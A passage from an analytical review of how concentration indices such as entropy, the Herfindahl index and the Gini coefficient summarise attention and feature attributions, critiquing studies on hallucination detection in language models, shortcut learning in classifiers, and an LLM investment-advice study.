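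Heads that read the same prompt share the same tokens, so it is possible either to average their entropies or to average their weights and then compute the entropy. If four heads each put all their weight on a different token, their average entropy is 0, but the entropy of their averaged weights is 1.39 nats, which would make attention look scattered even though every head is fully focused.

Averaging the index has its own weakness, because it almost hides a change in a few heads. If ten of a model's 1,024 heads each lose 3 units of entropy, the mean falls by only 0.03. If another ten gain 3 units at the same time, the mean doesn't change.

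Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, measured how much averaging across attention heads weakens hallucination detection in models that process images and text. They recorded how much attention each head paid to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output so far, then trained a logistic regression to predict whether a word in the output was hallucinated. Keeping the heads separate gave a higher AUROC than averaging them within each layer in all 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.15. Within a single model and task, more attention to the same source could accompany hallucination in one head and a faithful answer in another, so averaging cancels some of the information that predicts hallucination.

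Separate heads also give the regression many more inputs, which could explain some of the gain. But in a related test on two models and two tasks, Wang and colleagues kept the number of inputs the same and shuffled which head each reading came from. The AUROCs fell from 0.90–0.99 to 0.74–0.91, so it mattered which heads had changed.

They also tried reducing all the heads to one number without letting opposite changes cancel, by comparing each head with its own average on faithful answers and using only the overall size of the deviations. This gave AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.89 for yes-or-no questions, but only 0.56 and 0.68 for objects named in image descriptions.

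For text models, Ostmeier and colleagues averaged one minus the Herfindahl index over all heads and got a mean AUROC of 0.736 for detecting wrong answers, without any training. A classifier with a separate reading for each head reached 0.867 on the dataset it was trained on, but did no better than the plain average on other datasets.

The plain average also failed almost completely on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.54 across five datasets. The classifier reached 0.88 on trivia questions with the same model, so the heads did carry a signal, at least for that dataset, but extracting it requires labelled answers to similar questions. The relevant heads also have to be found again for each model, since van Dijk found no head position that the detector selected in all three model families tested.

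### Combining layers

An average over heads can still work well in the right layer. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that the head-averaged entropy of the last token's attention in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B detected hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.94 when the questions came with a passage of evidence. The result did not hold on datasets without such a passage. Averaging over all 32 layers would have given the first layer only 1/32 of the weight.

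More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, combined layers by measuring how much they differ. At each step of an answer, they averaged entropy over the heads in each layer to get E_l for layer l. They then took the standard deviation of these values across the L layers, where Ē is their mean:

D = √[(1/L) Σ_l (E_l − Ē)²]

D is called "temporal attention dispersion", but it compares layers at a single step and doesn't measure change over time. If three layers have entropies of 1, 3 and 5 at every step, D stays at 1.63. It also stays at 1.63 if the layers swap values or all three rise by 2. Because D uses head averages, it also doesn't measure differences between heads in the same layer. If half the heads in every layer have an entropy of 0 and half have an entropy of 4, every layer averages 2 and D is zero.

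More and Pawar tested the measure on mathematics problems with two Qwen2.5 models, which have 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. One logistic regression predicted wrong answers from D, the mean and maximum attention entropy, and a measure of attention confidence. Another used the entropy and probability of the model's output. Their AUROCs were:

| Problems | Model | Output measures | Attention measures | Gain |
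|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
| MATH-500 (competition level) | 1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500 (competition level) | 3B | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

The AUROC of the attention measures fell from row to row, and their gain over the output measures grew only because the output measures got worse even faster. This weakens More and Pawar's suggestion that attention dispersion becomes more informative with larger models and harder problems. The gains are also for the whole set of attention measures, and More and Pawar give no AUROC for D alone.

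For the 3B model, the mean and maximum entropy had large weights with opposite signs. A high maximum predicted a wrong answer, while a high mean predicted a right one when the other measures stayed the same. Together they roughly capture how far entropy peaks above its average for the answer, which an average over steps would hide. But two measures that rise and fall together often get opposite signs in a regression, and a longer answer has more chances to produce a high maximum. More and Pawar report no control for answer length.

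They acknowledge that they tested only mathematics and one model family, and that they didn't vary model size and difficulty independently. They had just 254 problems for the 3B model, and the sample may be biased because their software couldn't divide some solutions into steps. They also didn't compare their method with those that generate several answers and check whether the answers agree. The method requires access to the model's attention weights, so outsiders can't apply it to models such as GPT-4 or Claude.

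### Combining time steps within events

A system that runs continuously produces a new list many times a second, so long events can dominate an average over all the lists. He, Li and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, a study of how risky automated driving feels to passengers. They collected ratings of motorway videos from 2,164 people and estimated how perceived risk changed during 105 scripted events. They then used a neural network to predict this risk from 36 features of the vehicles' motion, such as speed and distance.

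He and colleagues converted the features' Shapley values to shares ten times a second and calculated the entropy, the top-one share and the effective number of features. They sorted these readings into 20 levels of risk and averaged each event's readings at each level before comparing events, so an event that spent 20 seconds at a level counted no more than one that spent a second there. They also sampled the same number of events at each level.

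Attributions became slightly more concentrated as perceived risk rose. Within events, the top-one share typically increased by about 0.01 for each point on the ten-point risk scale.

The features that mattered changed much more. At medium risk, features related to an immediate conflict, such as braking demand, accounted for 0.425 of the attributions when risk was stable and 0.582 when it was rising, and the other features accounted for the rest. The Herfindahl index for these two groups barely changes, from 0.511 when risk is stable to 0.513 when it is rising, even though the larger group has become the smaller one. Averaging the shares over both phases gives an almost even split and an index of 0.500.

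The overall trend also hides differences between types of event. He et al. describe the relationship between entropy and risk as mostly negative across all scenarios. In their results for individual events, entropy fell as risk rose in nearly all the events where a merging car braked hard, but it rose in 16 of the 27 events where the car already ahead braked hard. A monitor with one baseline for all braking events would treat a normal change in one type as a deviation, so each type needs its own baseline.

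## Does concentrated or scattered attention signal a failure?

With a separate baseline for each type of event, an engineer can see what is normal, but still has to decide whether unusually concentrated or unusually scattered attention should trigger an alarm. When a language model lacks the knowledge to answer, its attention may scatter because no token in the context stands out, or it may concentrate on one misleading word. Researchers have reported both patterns, sometimes on the same sets of questions.

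### A detector based on divergence from uniform attention

Van Dijk's detector uses the Theil index to measure how far each head's attention diverges from uniform weights. It calculates the index for every token in the answer and averages the results, which gives one number per head. A logistic regression combines these numbers into a probability that the answer is right, and a lasso penalty sets many of the heads' coefficients to zero.

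The tests covered three models and four sets of questions, with these AUROCs:

| Questions | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, multiple choice) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The TruthfulQA results come from only 272 questions per run, fewer than the 672 heads in the Llama model. The other sets had between 1,319 and 2,000 questions.

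On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the detector scored 0.78, compared with 0.71 for TOHA, another attention-based method, and 0.70 for two methods that generate several answers and check whether they agree. On TriviaQA with the Llama model, a classifier trained on hidden states (the vectors that pass between a model's layers) scored 0.850, slightly higher than the detector's 0.835. Van Dijk copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so differences in prompts or in how answers were marked could explain some of these gaps. Van Dijk's detector also needs labelled examples, unlike the two methods that compare several answers.

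Van Dijk then changed parts of the detector to see what mattered, using TriviaQA and the Llama model:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.858 |
| Each head's maximum over the answer instead of its mean | 0.795 |
| Without the 5 most heavily weighted heads | 0.857 |
| Without the 50 most heavily weighted heads | 0.872 |
| Without the early layers | 0.849 |
| Without the middle layers | 0.844 |
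| Without the late layers | 0.862 |

Only the switch to the maximum made a clear difference. The other changes are too small to interpret, because the AUROC for the same feature, model and dataset is 0.835, 0.858 or 0.871 in different parts of the paper. Still, losing 50 heads did no harm, so the remaining heads must carry much of the same information.

The index still gave an AUROC of 0.767 when calculated from the prompt alone. The detector may therefore work partly by picking out difficult questions, which is useful for deciding which answers to check but isn't evidence that something went wrong while the model was answering.

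### Which direction does this signal take?

The AUROCs don't show whether wrong answers come with concentrated or scattered attention, because the regression can give one head a positive weight and another a negative one. Van Dijk's explanations also support both possibilities. In the introduction, Van Dijk associates reliable knowledge with concentrated attention. In the methods section, Van Dijk proposes that hallucinations arise when attention concentrates on misleading tokens, but adds that near-uniform attention is more likely where the model lacks knowledge.

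The results mostly suggest that concentrated attention, rather than scattered attention, signals a failure. For each answer, van Dijk took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence values. All three tended to be higher for wrong answers, with the widest gap at the 99th. Wrong answers therefore differed mainly in their moments of extreme concentration, not in typical behaviour.

If extreme moments carried most of the signal, each head's maximum should have worked about as well as its mean, but it did worse. Van Dijk attributes the drop to "consistent attention diffusion", which suggests scattered rather than concentrated attention. According to the paper's limitations section, high divergence in a particular head also can't simply be read as a sign of a wrong answer. The results support a tendency towards extreme concentration across all heads together, but the detector relies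 on a mixture of heads.

Answer length may have contributed to this tendency. In van Dijk's checks, length alone had an AUROC of 0.36 for identifying right answers, so wrong answers were usually longer. Suppose the context grows from 40 to 60 tokens, and a head that divided its attention equally among 10 tokens now divides it equally among 12. Its entropy rises from 2.30 to 2.48, which looks like scattering. But its divergence from uniform attention also rises, from log(40/10), or 1.39, to log(60/12), or 1.61, which looks like concentration. Two researchers studying the same long, wrong answers could therefore report opposite signs for the link between concentration and error if one used entropy and the other used divergence.

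Van Dijk also reports that the extreme readings fall mainly on factual words, based on named entities making up 73% of the words in the top 1%. That share is close to chance, because named entities made up 67% of all 1,445 words analyzed. The top 1% is about 15 words, so roughly 11 were named entities, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

### Evidence for scattered attention

Ostmeier and colleagues chose the direction of their measure, one minus the Herfindahl index, before looking at any data. If p_i is a token's attention weight, the softmax makes that weight change at a rate of p_i(1 − p_i) as the token's own relevance score changes. Adding these rates over all tokens gives:

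Σ p_i(1 − p_i) = 1 − Σ p_i²

A head with scattered attention has a larger total, so further training can change it more easily. Ostmeier and colleagues reasoned that the heads used for well-learned facts have already stabilized during training, so scattered attention should indicate an answer with less support in the training data.

They checked this on five versions of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, saved at different stages of training. On the trivia questions where the right answer had gained the most probability between versions, attention became more concentrated than on other questions. The effect was statistically clear but tiny, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that how much a head changes depends on the size of the training signal that reaches it, which they didn't measure.

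Across five models, the plain average over all heads had an AUROC of 0.88 on competition mathematics and 0.81 on medical exam questions, but only 0.69 on trivia, 0.67 on HotpotQA and 0.63 on fact-checking. It worked best on the three Qwen3 models, where its AUROC averaged 0.80 to 0.82.

In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found higher attention entropy in hallucinated outputs from two older models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. But the values for hallucinated and factual outputs overlapped so much that a classifier using entropy was right only 60% to 66% of the time. When they trained the Llama-2 classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, its accuracy fell to between 50% and 54%.

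*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports the highest AUROC for entropy alone, 0.94, for the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B on questions with a passage of evidence. Entropy there was higher for wrong answers, and the same measure reached 0.902 for Mistral-7B and 0.866 for Qwen2.5-7B. On three datasets without a passage, even the best of three layers gave only 0.489 to 0.774. The models read a question followed by a right or wrong answer from an existing dataset, rather than writing their own answers, and the detector used the attention of the answer's last token.

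The paper's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer. But in the first layer, no information has yet moved between tokens, so a head can only compare the last token itself with the tokens before it. It could detect that the answer's last word also appears in the passage, but not whether the passage supports the answer as a whole. If the wrong answers were longer, the extra tokens could also have raised entropy. A classifier trained on hidden states reached at least 0.997 on the same questions, so entropy wasn't the best available signal even there.

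### Evidence for concentrated attention

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, associate hallucination with attention collapsing onto a few tokens. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives from later tokens. Their detector, SinkProbe, is a logistic regression on the largest sink scores from every head. It had the highest AUROC of seven methods in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, and most of its AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.90.

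A sink score measures how much attention a token receives from later tokens, while a Herfindahl index measures how concentrated attention is at one step. Suppose ten tokens each put all their attention on a single earlier token. The Herfindahl index is 1 for each of the ten, whether they all attend to the same token or to ten different ones. The highest sink score is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. SinkProbe can therefore detect that attention keeps returning to one token, which an average of the ten indices would miss.

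The evidence on whether concentrated or scattered attention signals a failure is weaker than the AUROCs suggest. Binkowski and colleagues judged each sink score's importance by the absolute size of its regression weight, which doesn't show whether a larger score meant an error was more or less likely. They also found that the useful sinks tended to have long value vectors, which affect the head's output. A monitor that counted every sink as a warning would mostly measure attention to the first token, which is harmless.

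*SAGE* (2026) reports that 88.4% of hallucination errors in models that process images and text occurred within five steps after a sink token. These sinks are often punctuation marks, which are common. If every sixth token were a sink, 83% of all tokens would fall within five steps after one, so the 88.4% is hard to interpret without the same percentage for correct words.

Papers can disagree about whether hallucinations go with higher or lower values of even a single measure. The "attention score", for example, averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. Binkowski and colleagues say that earlier work observed lower scores for hallucinated text, while *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) says that hallucinations go with higher scores.

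### Attention to the preceding token

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2026, first released in 2025), Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues looked at where attention goes instead of how evenly it spreads. They asked Llama-3.1-8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. The model wrongly mentioned a falcon, when the right answer was gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the previous token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where this attention dropped sharply.

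The same pattern appeared in other answers and models, but only in a few heads, and averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid it. The researchers call these heads "uncertainty-aware". They find one in each layer without labels, by picking the head that gives the preceding token the most attention on average. Attention to the token two places back differed less between right and wrong answers, and attention to earlier tokens hardly differed at all.

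Their detector, RAUQ, combines this attention with the model's own confidence. In its basic form, the confidence score for token i is:

c_i = α p_i + (1 − α) a_i c_(i−1)

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, a_i is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, and c_(i−1) is the preceding token's confidence score. A low score for one token therefore lowers the score of the next. The detector averages −log c_i over the answer and takes the highest value among the middle layers.

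On average, RAUQ was the best or second-best method for each of question answering, summarisation and translation. But attention accounts for only part of its performance. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how much rejecting the most doubtful answers improves the quality of the rest, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random. For Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only score reached 0.101 when averaged over all heads and 0.144 with the selected heads, while the full method reached 0.413. For models trained to follow instructions, they set α to 0.9, which gives the attention term a weight of only 0.1.

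An index that ignores position can't identify this pattern reliably. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the preceding token, 0.2 to the first token, 0.1 to a name in the question, and 0.025 to each of eight others. The preceding token's share then falls to 0.1. What happens to the index depends on where the other 0.4 goes:

| Where the 0.4 goes | Herfindahl index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
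| Before the change | 0.305 | 1.64 |
| To the first token | 0.385 | 1.50 |
| To the name in the question | 0.305 | 1.64 |
| Evenly to the eight others | 0.105 | 2.34 |

The drop that Vazhentsev and colleagues link to errors is the same in all three cases, but the head looks more concentrated in one, unchanged in another and more scattered in the third. This could explain some of the conflicting signs in other studies, although nobody has tested that directly.

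Wang and colleagues compared entropy with a lookback ratio, which measures how much attention goes back to earlier tokens, on the same real data. The lookback ratio classified 75% to 87% of outputs correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for entropy.

### Why one fixed threshold fails

The table sets out the direction that each study reports:

| Study | What it measures | Pattern in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
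| Ostmeier and colleagues | One minus the Herfindahl index | Scattered, with almost no signal in Llama-3.1-8B |
| *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* | First-layer entropy | Scattered, when there is a passage |
| Wang and colleagues | Entropy | Scattered, with a large overlap |
| van Dijk | Theil index | More moments of extreme concentration |
| Binkowski and colleagues | Attention that the main tokens receive | Concentrated, by the researchers' interpretation |
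| Acharya and colleagues | Gini coefficients for text and image | In one model, concentrated on text and scattered over the image |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Attention to the preceding token | Lower, so concentration could go either way |

An engineer who sets an alarm only for high entropy would miss errors that come with concentrated attention, and an alarm only for low entropy would miss errors that come with scattered attention. Setting both would cover both cases but cause more false alarms, and one of the two may detect no errors.

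The normal level of attention entropy also varies with the input. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model retrieved text raised its entropy even among correct answers. A threshold set before a company added document search to its chatbot could therefore flag good answers afterwards, much as a threshold set on short contexts can fail on long ones.

### What a trained detector adds and costs

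A regression with a separate input for each head, like those of van Dijk and of Acharya and colleagues, can work even if concentrated attention signals failure in some heads and scattered attention signals it in others. But it requires a set of labelled answers from the same model. Ostmeier and colleagues trained on up to 30,000 questions per dataset, although about a fifth of them would have been enough.

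Labels can also be wrong. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to mark which tokens were hallucinated. On 75 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human expert had a kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The larger cost appears when the task changes. Matys and colleagues trained several detectors for Llama-2 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and tested them on HotpotQA and on two sets of news summaries. The AUROCs were:

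| Input to the detector | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | XSum summaries | CNN/Daily Mail summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.945 | 0.717 | 0.625 | 0.629 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.833 | 0.752 | 0.643 | 0.681 |
| Each head's total attention to the passage | 0.799 | 0.723 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

The hidden-state detector did best on the questions it was trained for but worst on everything else. Total attention to the passage, the simplest measure, lost the least performance. When detectors were trained on summaries and tested on questions, the lookback ratio fell to 0.52 on both sets, little better than guessing.

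Ostmeier and colleagues' trained detector also lost its advantage on new datasets, but its score fell less than that of a detector based on hidden states, which dropped from 0.87 to 0.62. RAUQ, which needs no labels, did slightly worse than trained detectors on the tasks they were trained on and much better on new ones. Van Dijk didn't test transfer between datasets, so the AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95 apply only where an engineer has labelled answers to similar questions.

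These experiments don't show which index makes the best detector. No published study seems to compare the Gini coefficient, entropy and the Herfindahl index on the same data. Matys and colleagues come closest, but they tested the entropy of attention over the passage alongside total attention, the similarity between heads and each head's distance from its layer's average, rather than the Gini coefficient or the Herfindahl index. The studies that use the Gini coefficient, the Theil index and the Herfindahl index differ in their models, questions and labels, so we can't use their AUROCs to rank the three. A fair comparison would take little work, because a researcher could calculate every index from the same attention weights and train the same regression on each.

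## Can a concentration index tell sound reliance from a shortcut?

Even if such a comparison found a clear winner, that index would be anonymous like the others, meaning that its value doesn't depend on which reasons the model relies on. A model can therefore switch from a good reason to a bad one without changing its Gini coefficient, entropy or Herfindahl index.

Suppose the lender adds a sixth column to the credit model, recording which branch took the application. One branch happened to handle most of the loans that later defaulted, so the branch column predicts default in the training data, although it has no bearing on whether a new applicant can repay. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Model A puts 0.90 of its reliance on income, Model B puts 0.90 on the branch, and both put 0.02 on each of the remaining five columns. Both models have a Herfindahl index of 0.81 and a Gini coefficient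 of 0.73.

Anonymity makes sense for incomes because a person's name shouldn't affect how much their poverty counts. But some economists also want to know why incomes differ. *Measuring unfair (in)equality*, a study of Norway from 1986 to 2005, extends the Gini coefficient to separate fair from unfair differences. By this measure, pre-tax incomes became less fair, although their ordinary Gini coefficient fell.

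### Listing sound and unsound features

The simplest remedy is to add up the shares of the features that the engineer considers unsound. The total is 0.02 for model A and 0.90 for model B. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the branch column will leave it out of the total. It is safer to list the acceptable features and add up the shares of everything else, because the total then includes an unsuspected shortcut.

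This works for a table with six columns. It is harder for text, where the same word can be evidence in one question and a distraction in another. For images, a person or a segmentation model has to mark the relevant region. An approved column can also contain a shortcut. If one branch rounds incomes to the nearest thousand and the others don't, a model could infer the branch from the last three digits of the income.

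### Divergence from justified reliance

An engineer can go further and specify how much reliance each feature deserves. Comparing the index of these reference shares with the index of the actual shares isn't enough. As Cowell, Flachaire and Bandyopadhyay (2009), in *Goodness-of-Fit*, point out, two different distributions can have the same index, because a rise in inequality in one part can offset a fall in another. They compare the two lists unit by unit instead. If r_i is the reference share of feature i, their measure is:

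J(α) = [Σ s_i^α r_i^(1 − α) − 1] / [α(α − 1)]

When every r_i is 1/n, this is the generalized entropy index, so using the Theil index means choosing equal reliance as the reference, which few lenders would do for a credit model.

Suppose the lender sets the reference shares at 0.40 for income, 0.25 for debt, 0.15 for years in the job, 0.10 each for the oldest account and recent applications, and zero for the branch. At α = 1, the divergence is infinite for both models, because both give the branch some share and the reference gives it none. At α = 0.5, where the scale runs from 0 to 4, the divergence is 0.74 for model A and 2.78 for model B. Model A scores above zero because it gives too little weight to the applicant's debts.

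Choosing the reference is the difficult part. *Measuring Unfair Inequality* (Hufe, Kanbur and Peichl, 2018) builds one for incomes from two principles: circumstances beyond people's control, such as sex and parents' background, shouldn't affect their prospects, and nobody should be poor. It then measures how far actual incomes diverge from that reference. By this standard, most of the growth in US inequality from the early 1980s to the early 1990s was fair, and most of the growth after that was unfair.

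These results depend on where the researchers draw the poverty line and which circumstances are in the data. Estimates of unequal opportunity tend to be too low when a circumstance is missing. A lender has the same problem if it gives a generous reference share to a column without realising that the column reveals the branch.

A second model can supply the reference instead. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares an image model's attribution maps with those of two other models. One learns the same task from data balanced by a sensitive attribute, and the other learns to predict the attribute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) removes the pattern that the balanced model explains and checks whether the remainder resembles the attribute model's map. The engineer doesn't have to write down reference shares, but does need labels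 for the attribute, enough data to balance, and two more models. If the balanced model has learned some other shortcut, the reference will include it.

### When any dominant input is a failure

An anonymous index can be enough when a sound decision has to draw on several inputs. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) studied such a case by asking four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4) to divide a portfolio among 20 investment products for each of 1,000 invented clients. The clients were created by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the full range of each characteristic and keeps the characteristics nearly uncorrelated.

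They then grouped the products into seven asset classes. For each class, they trained a surrogate, a simpler model that uses the client's characteristics to predict the percentage GPT allocated to that class. The surrogate was either a random forest or a ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large coefficients), whichever predicted a larger fraction of the variation in allocations (R²) for clients it hadn't seen. Finally, they converted the surrogate's feature importances to shares and calculated the Herfindahl index of those shares.

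GPT-4o's advice was the most concentrated. The last two columns give the share of the most important feature:

| Asset class | Herfindahl index | R² | Most important feature | Share, no web search | Share, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | 0.780 | 0.882 | Risk tolerance | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| Tax-advantaged accounts | 0.704 | 0.843 | Has an education goal | 83.8% | 60.7% |
| Cash and savings | 0.683 | 0.827 | Risk tolerance | 82.4% | 42.1% |

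For equities, the effective number of features is 1.28. The square of risk tolerance's share is 0.778, so the other features together add only 0.002 to the index. The newer models relied less on risk tolerance, with shares of 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% for Mini and 55% for the full model.

Because the clients' characteristics varied almost independently, a characteristic that predicts the advice probably also affects it, so the index summarises something close to reliance. An engineer who fitted the same surrogate to real clients couldn't assume this, because older clients usually have more savings and different goals.

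Ross and Lo argue that, whatever the right portfolio for a client is, no single feature should almost determine it, because US rules on suitable advice require several. The federal regulation, as published on eCFR, lists age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, has a similar list for recommendations outside that regulation, but notes that not every factor is relevant in every situation. The rules therefore don't require equal weights, and an engineer shouldn't aim for the lowest possible index.

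Ross and Lo also distinguish a client's willingness to take risks from their capacity to do so. A client who describes themselves as aggressive but needs the money next year is willing to take risks but lacks the capacity. Ross and Lo cite earlier work by Christian Fieberg and colleagues, who found the same dependence on risk tolerance but considered it broadly appropriate rather than a failure.

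A high concentration index can reflect sound reliance. The tax-advantaged accounts included a college savings plan, which is of little use to a client with no education to pay for, so it is sensible to rely mainly on the education goal. Yet the index is higher for these accounts than for cash and savings, where risk tolerance outweighs the client's need for ready money. A low index does not prove that advice is suitable either, since an adviser that relied equally on ten irrelevant facts would have an index of 0.10.

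### Poor fits and extra columns

Ross and Lo warn against drawing conclusions from the index when R² is low. Suppose a surrogate has an R² of 0.20 and puts all its importance on risk tolerance. The index is 1, but the surrogate fails to capture 80% of the variation in the advice, which may come from randomness or a complicated combination of features. A high index indicates over-reliance only when R² is also high.

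When Ross and Lo required GPT-4o to search the web before advising, the concentration index fell by 65% for cash and savings and by 45% for tax-advantaged accounts. They conclude that the advice drew on more of the client's characteristics. But R² also fell for most asset classes, so part of the change could be noise from the search results, which a surrogate may attribute to many features.

The paper reports that the index for equities rose by 16%, which conflicts with the shares in its appendix. If risk tolerance has a share of 80.8%, the index can't exceed 0.69, so it must have fallen by at least 11%. The effects on the GPT-5.4 models were smaller and mixed.

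A lower index also didn't mean more personalized advice. GPT-4o had the most concentrated reliance but the least similar portfolios across clients, since portfolios can vary widely based on a single characteristic. All three GPT-5.4 models produced more similar portfolios with web search.

The way features are encoded also affects the index. Ross and Lo's one-hot encoding splits risk tolerance into four columns. If risk tolerance's 88.2% share for equities had been divided equally among those columns, the index would have been about 0.20 instead of the reported 0.78, so nearly all the importance must have fallen on a single column. Age and income keep one column each, so the same reliance on a numerical feature can look more concentrated. As with other split units, the engineer should add up the importances of the levels before computing the index.

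The index also depends on the type of surrogate. Suppose the advice depends on two independent, standardised features with coefficients of 3 and 1. In ridge regression, the shares come from the sizes of the coefficients, so they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the index is 0.625. A random forest's shares come from how much each feature reduces the variance, which depends on the squared coefficients. This gives shares of about 0.9 and 0.1 and an index of 0.82.

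### Swapping the parts of a ship

Researchers can also measure reliance by changing one input at a time. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) did this for classifiers that identify a ship's type from a photograph. Cranes, stacked containers and other parts of the superstructure distinguish most types better than the hull does, so heavy reliance on the hull may be a shortcut.

HullProbe divides the hull and the superstructure into three parts each. It replaces parts of one ship with the matching parts of another and runs the classifier on all 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A part's influence is the probability that swapping it changes whether the prediction is correct. Visible seams can also change a prediction, so Mohammad and Younis repeat the swaps with ships of the same type and subtract the influence they measure there. This reduces the average influence of a part from 0.18 to 0.06, so about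 two-thirds of the apparent influence was unrelated to the ship's type.

To validate the method, they planted shortcuts in known locations. They trained classifiers to tell two classes of ship apart by the superstructure, but grafted one of two hulls onto each ship so that hull and class had a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. They used ordinary training and four de-biasing methods, which aim to reduce dependence on shortcuts. They then measured how often swapping the hull changed a correct prediction, and compared this with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and hull where the classifier does worst.

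Across 45 trained classifiers, the share of correct predictions that changed when the hull was swapped had a correlation of −0.94 with worst-group accuracy. With ordinary training, swapping the hull changed 56% of correct predictions, and worst-group accuracy was 20%. With the best de-biasing method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), swapping changed 12%, and worst-group accuracy was 65%. The test is partly circular because the researchers planted and measured the shortcut with the same kind of graft. When they checked one shortcut using a third hull that the classifiers had never seen, the effect was weaker but still fell from 23% with ordinary training to 12% with DFR.

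### Attribution to the hull and reliance on it

In a separate experiment, Mohammad and Younis tinted the hulls red or blue to create the shortcut. They compared the effect of changing the colour with the share of attribution that the hull received from Integrated Gradients, from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations, and from RISE, which hides random regions of the image:

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Predictions changed by recolouring | Grad-CAM share | Integrated Gradients share | RISE share |
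|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Balanced subsampling | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| GroupDRO | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| DFR | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The effect of recolouring varied by 0.27 across the training methods, while the attribution shares varied by at most 0.05. Because the scales differ, proportional changes are a fairer comparison. From ordinary training to DFR, the effect of recolouring fell by 69%, the Grad-CAM share by 9% and the Integrated Gradients share by 5%. The hull covers about 12% of the image, and RISE gave it no more than that share of the attribution.

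Better axioms can't solve this problem, because an index can satisfy every axiom and still summarise the wrong quantity. If we treat the hull and the rest of the image as two units, the Herfindahl index of the Grad-CAM shares rises from 0.55 with ordinary training to 0.57 with DFR. The index correctly summarises the attributions, but they hardly reflect the change in reliance. Naming the shortcut doesn't help either, because the hull's attribution share is already the share of a named group.

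*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, traces many of their failures to this kind of mismatch, such as treating an attribution as a causal effect when the method doesn't measure one. Surrogates can have the same fault. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how hiding a concept such as a smile changes a classifier's output. On photographs of faces, the concept rankings from an existing surrogate method correlated with these effects at only 0.16 to 0.29.

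### Applying the indices to measured effects

Defenders of these indices can reply that the attributions are at fault, and that the same formulas work on measured effects. HullProbe's results can be used to test this. On real ships without a planted shortcut, the corrected influences of the six parts give an effective number of 5.2, so the classifier uses almost all of them. For a car classifier, the roof and windows dominate, so the effective number is only 1.75 out of five, with one slightly negative influence counted as zero.

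A concentration index doesn't show which parts a model relies on, even when it is computed from measured effects. The de-biasing method CutMix reduced the proportion of ships that a single swap could cause the classifier to mislabel from 51% to 42%, so the classifier depended less on any one part. But the hull's share of the total influence stayed at about 0.39. An engineer who tracked only concentration might think that CutMix had weakened the suspected shortcut.

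Even the hull's share doesn't show whether relying on the hull is wrong. The hull accounted for 46% of the influence in the main classifier. Yet when Mohammad and Younis combined the hull of one ship type with the superstructure of another, the classifier followed the superstructure 73% of the time and the hull 5%. The hull may also be good evidence for some types of ship.

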